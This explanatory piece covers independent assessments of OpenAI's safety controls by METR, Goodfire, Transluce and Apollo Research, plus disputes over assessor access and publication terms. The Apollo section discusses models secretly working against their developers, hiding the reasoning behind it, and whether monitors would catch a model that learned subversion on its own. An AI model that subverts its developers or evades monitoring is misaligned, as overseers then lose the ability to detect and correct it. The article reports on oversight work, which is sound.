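Developers write their own safety cases, mostly from internal evidence. Laws and agreements add some outside pressure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces "catastrophic" risks, as defined in California's law on frontier AI, and "systemic" risks under the EU AI Act. Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. These assessments test whether the company's safeguards work, which is a narrower question than whether a particular model is safe.

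ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside organisations. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, so it is the only one of the four whose main job is to check the proxy scores.

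Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

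Finding no subversion in tests and internal use is reassuring only if the assessors could have detected it, so they also need evidence that they could. They can get some by training a model to behave subversively and checking whether the monitors catch it, although a model that learned subversion by itself might be harder to catch.

Some researchers say that the assessors don't have enough access. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Conversations with employees can reveal problems that nobody has built a test for. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

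The terms of publication also affect how much the public can rely on the results. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that would have let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says it didn't change any conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
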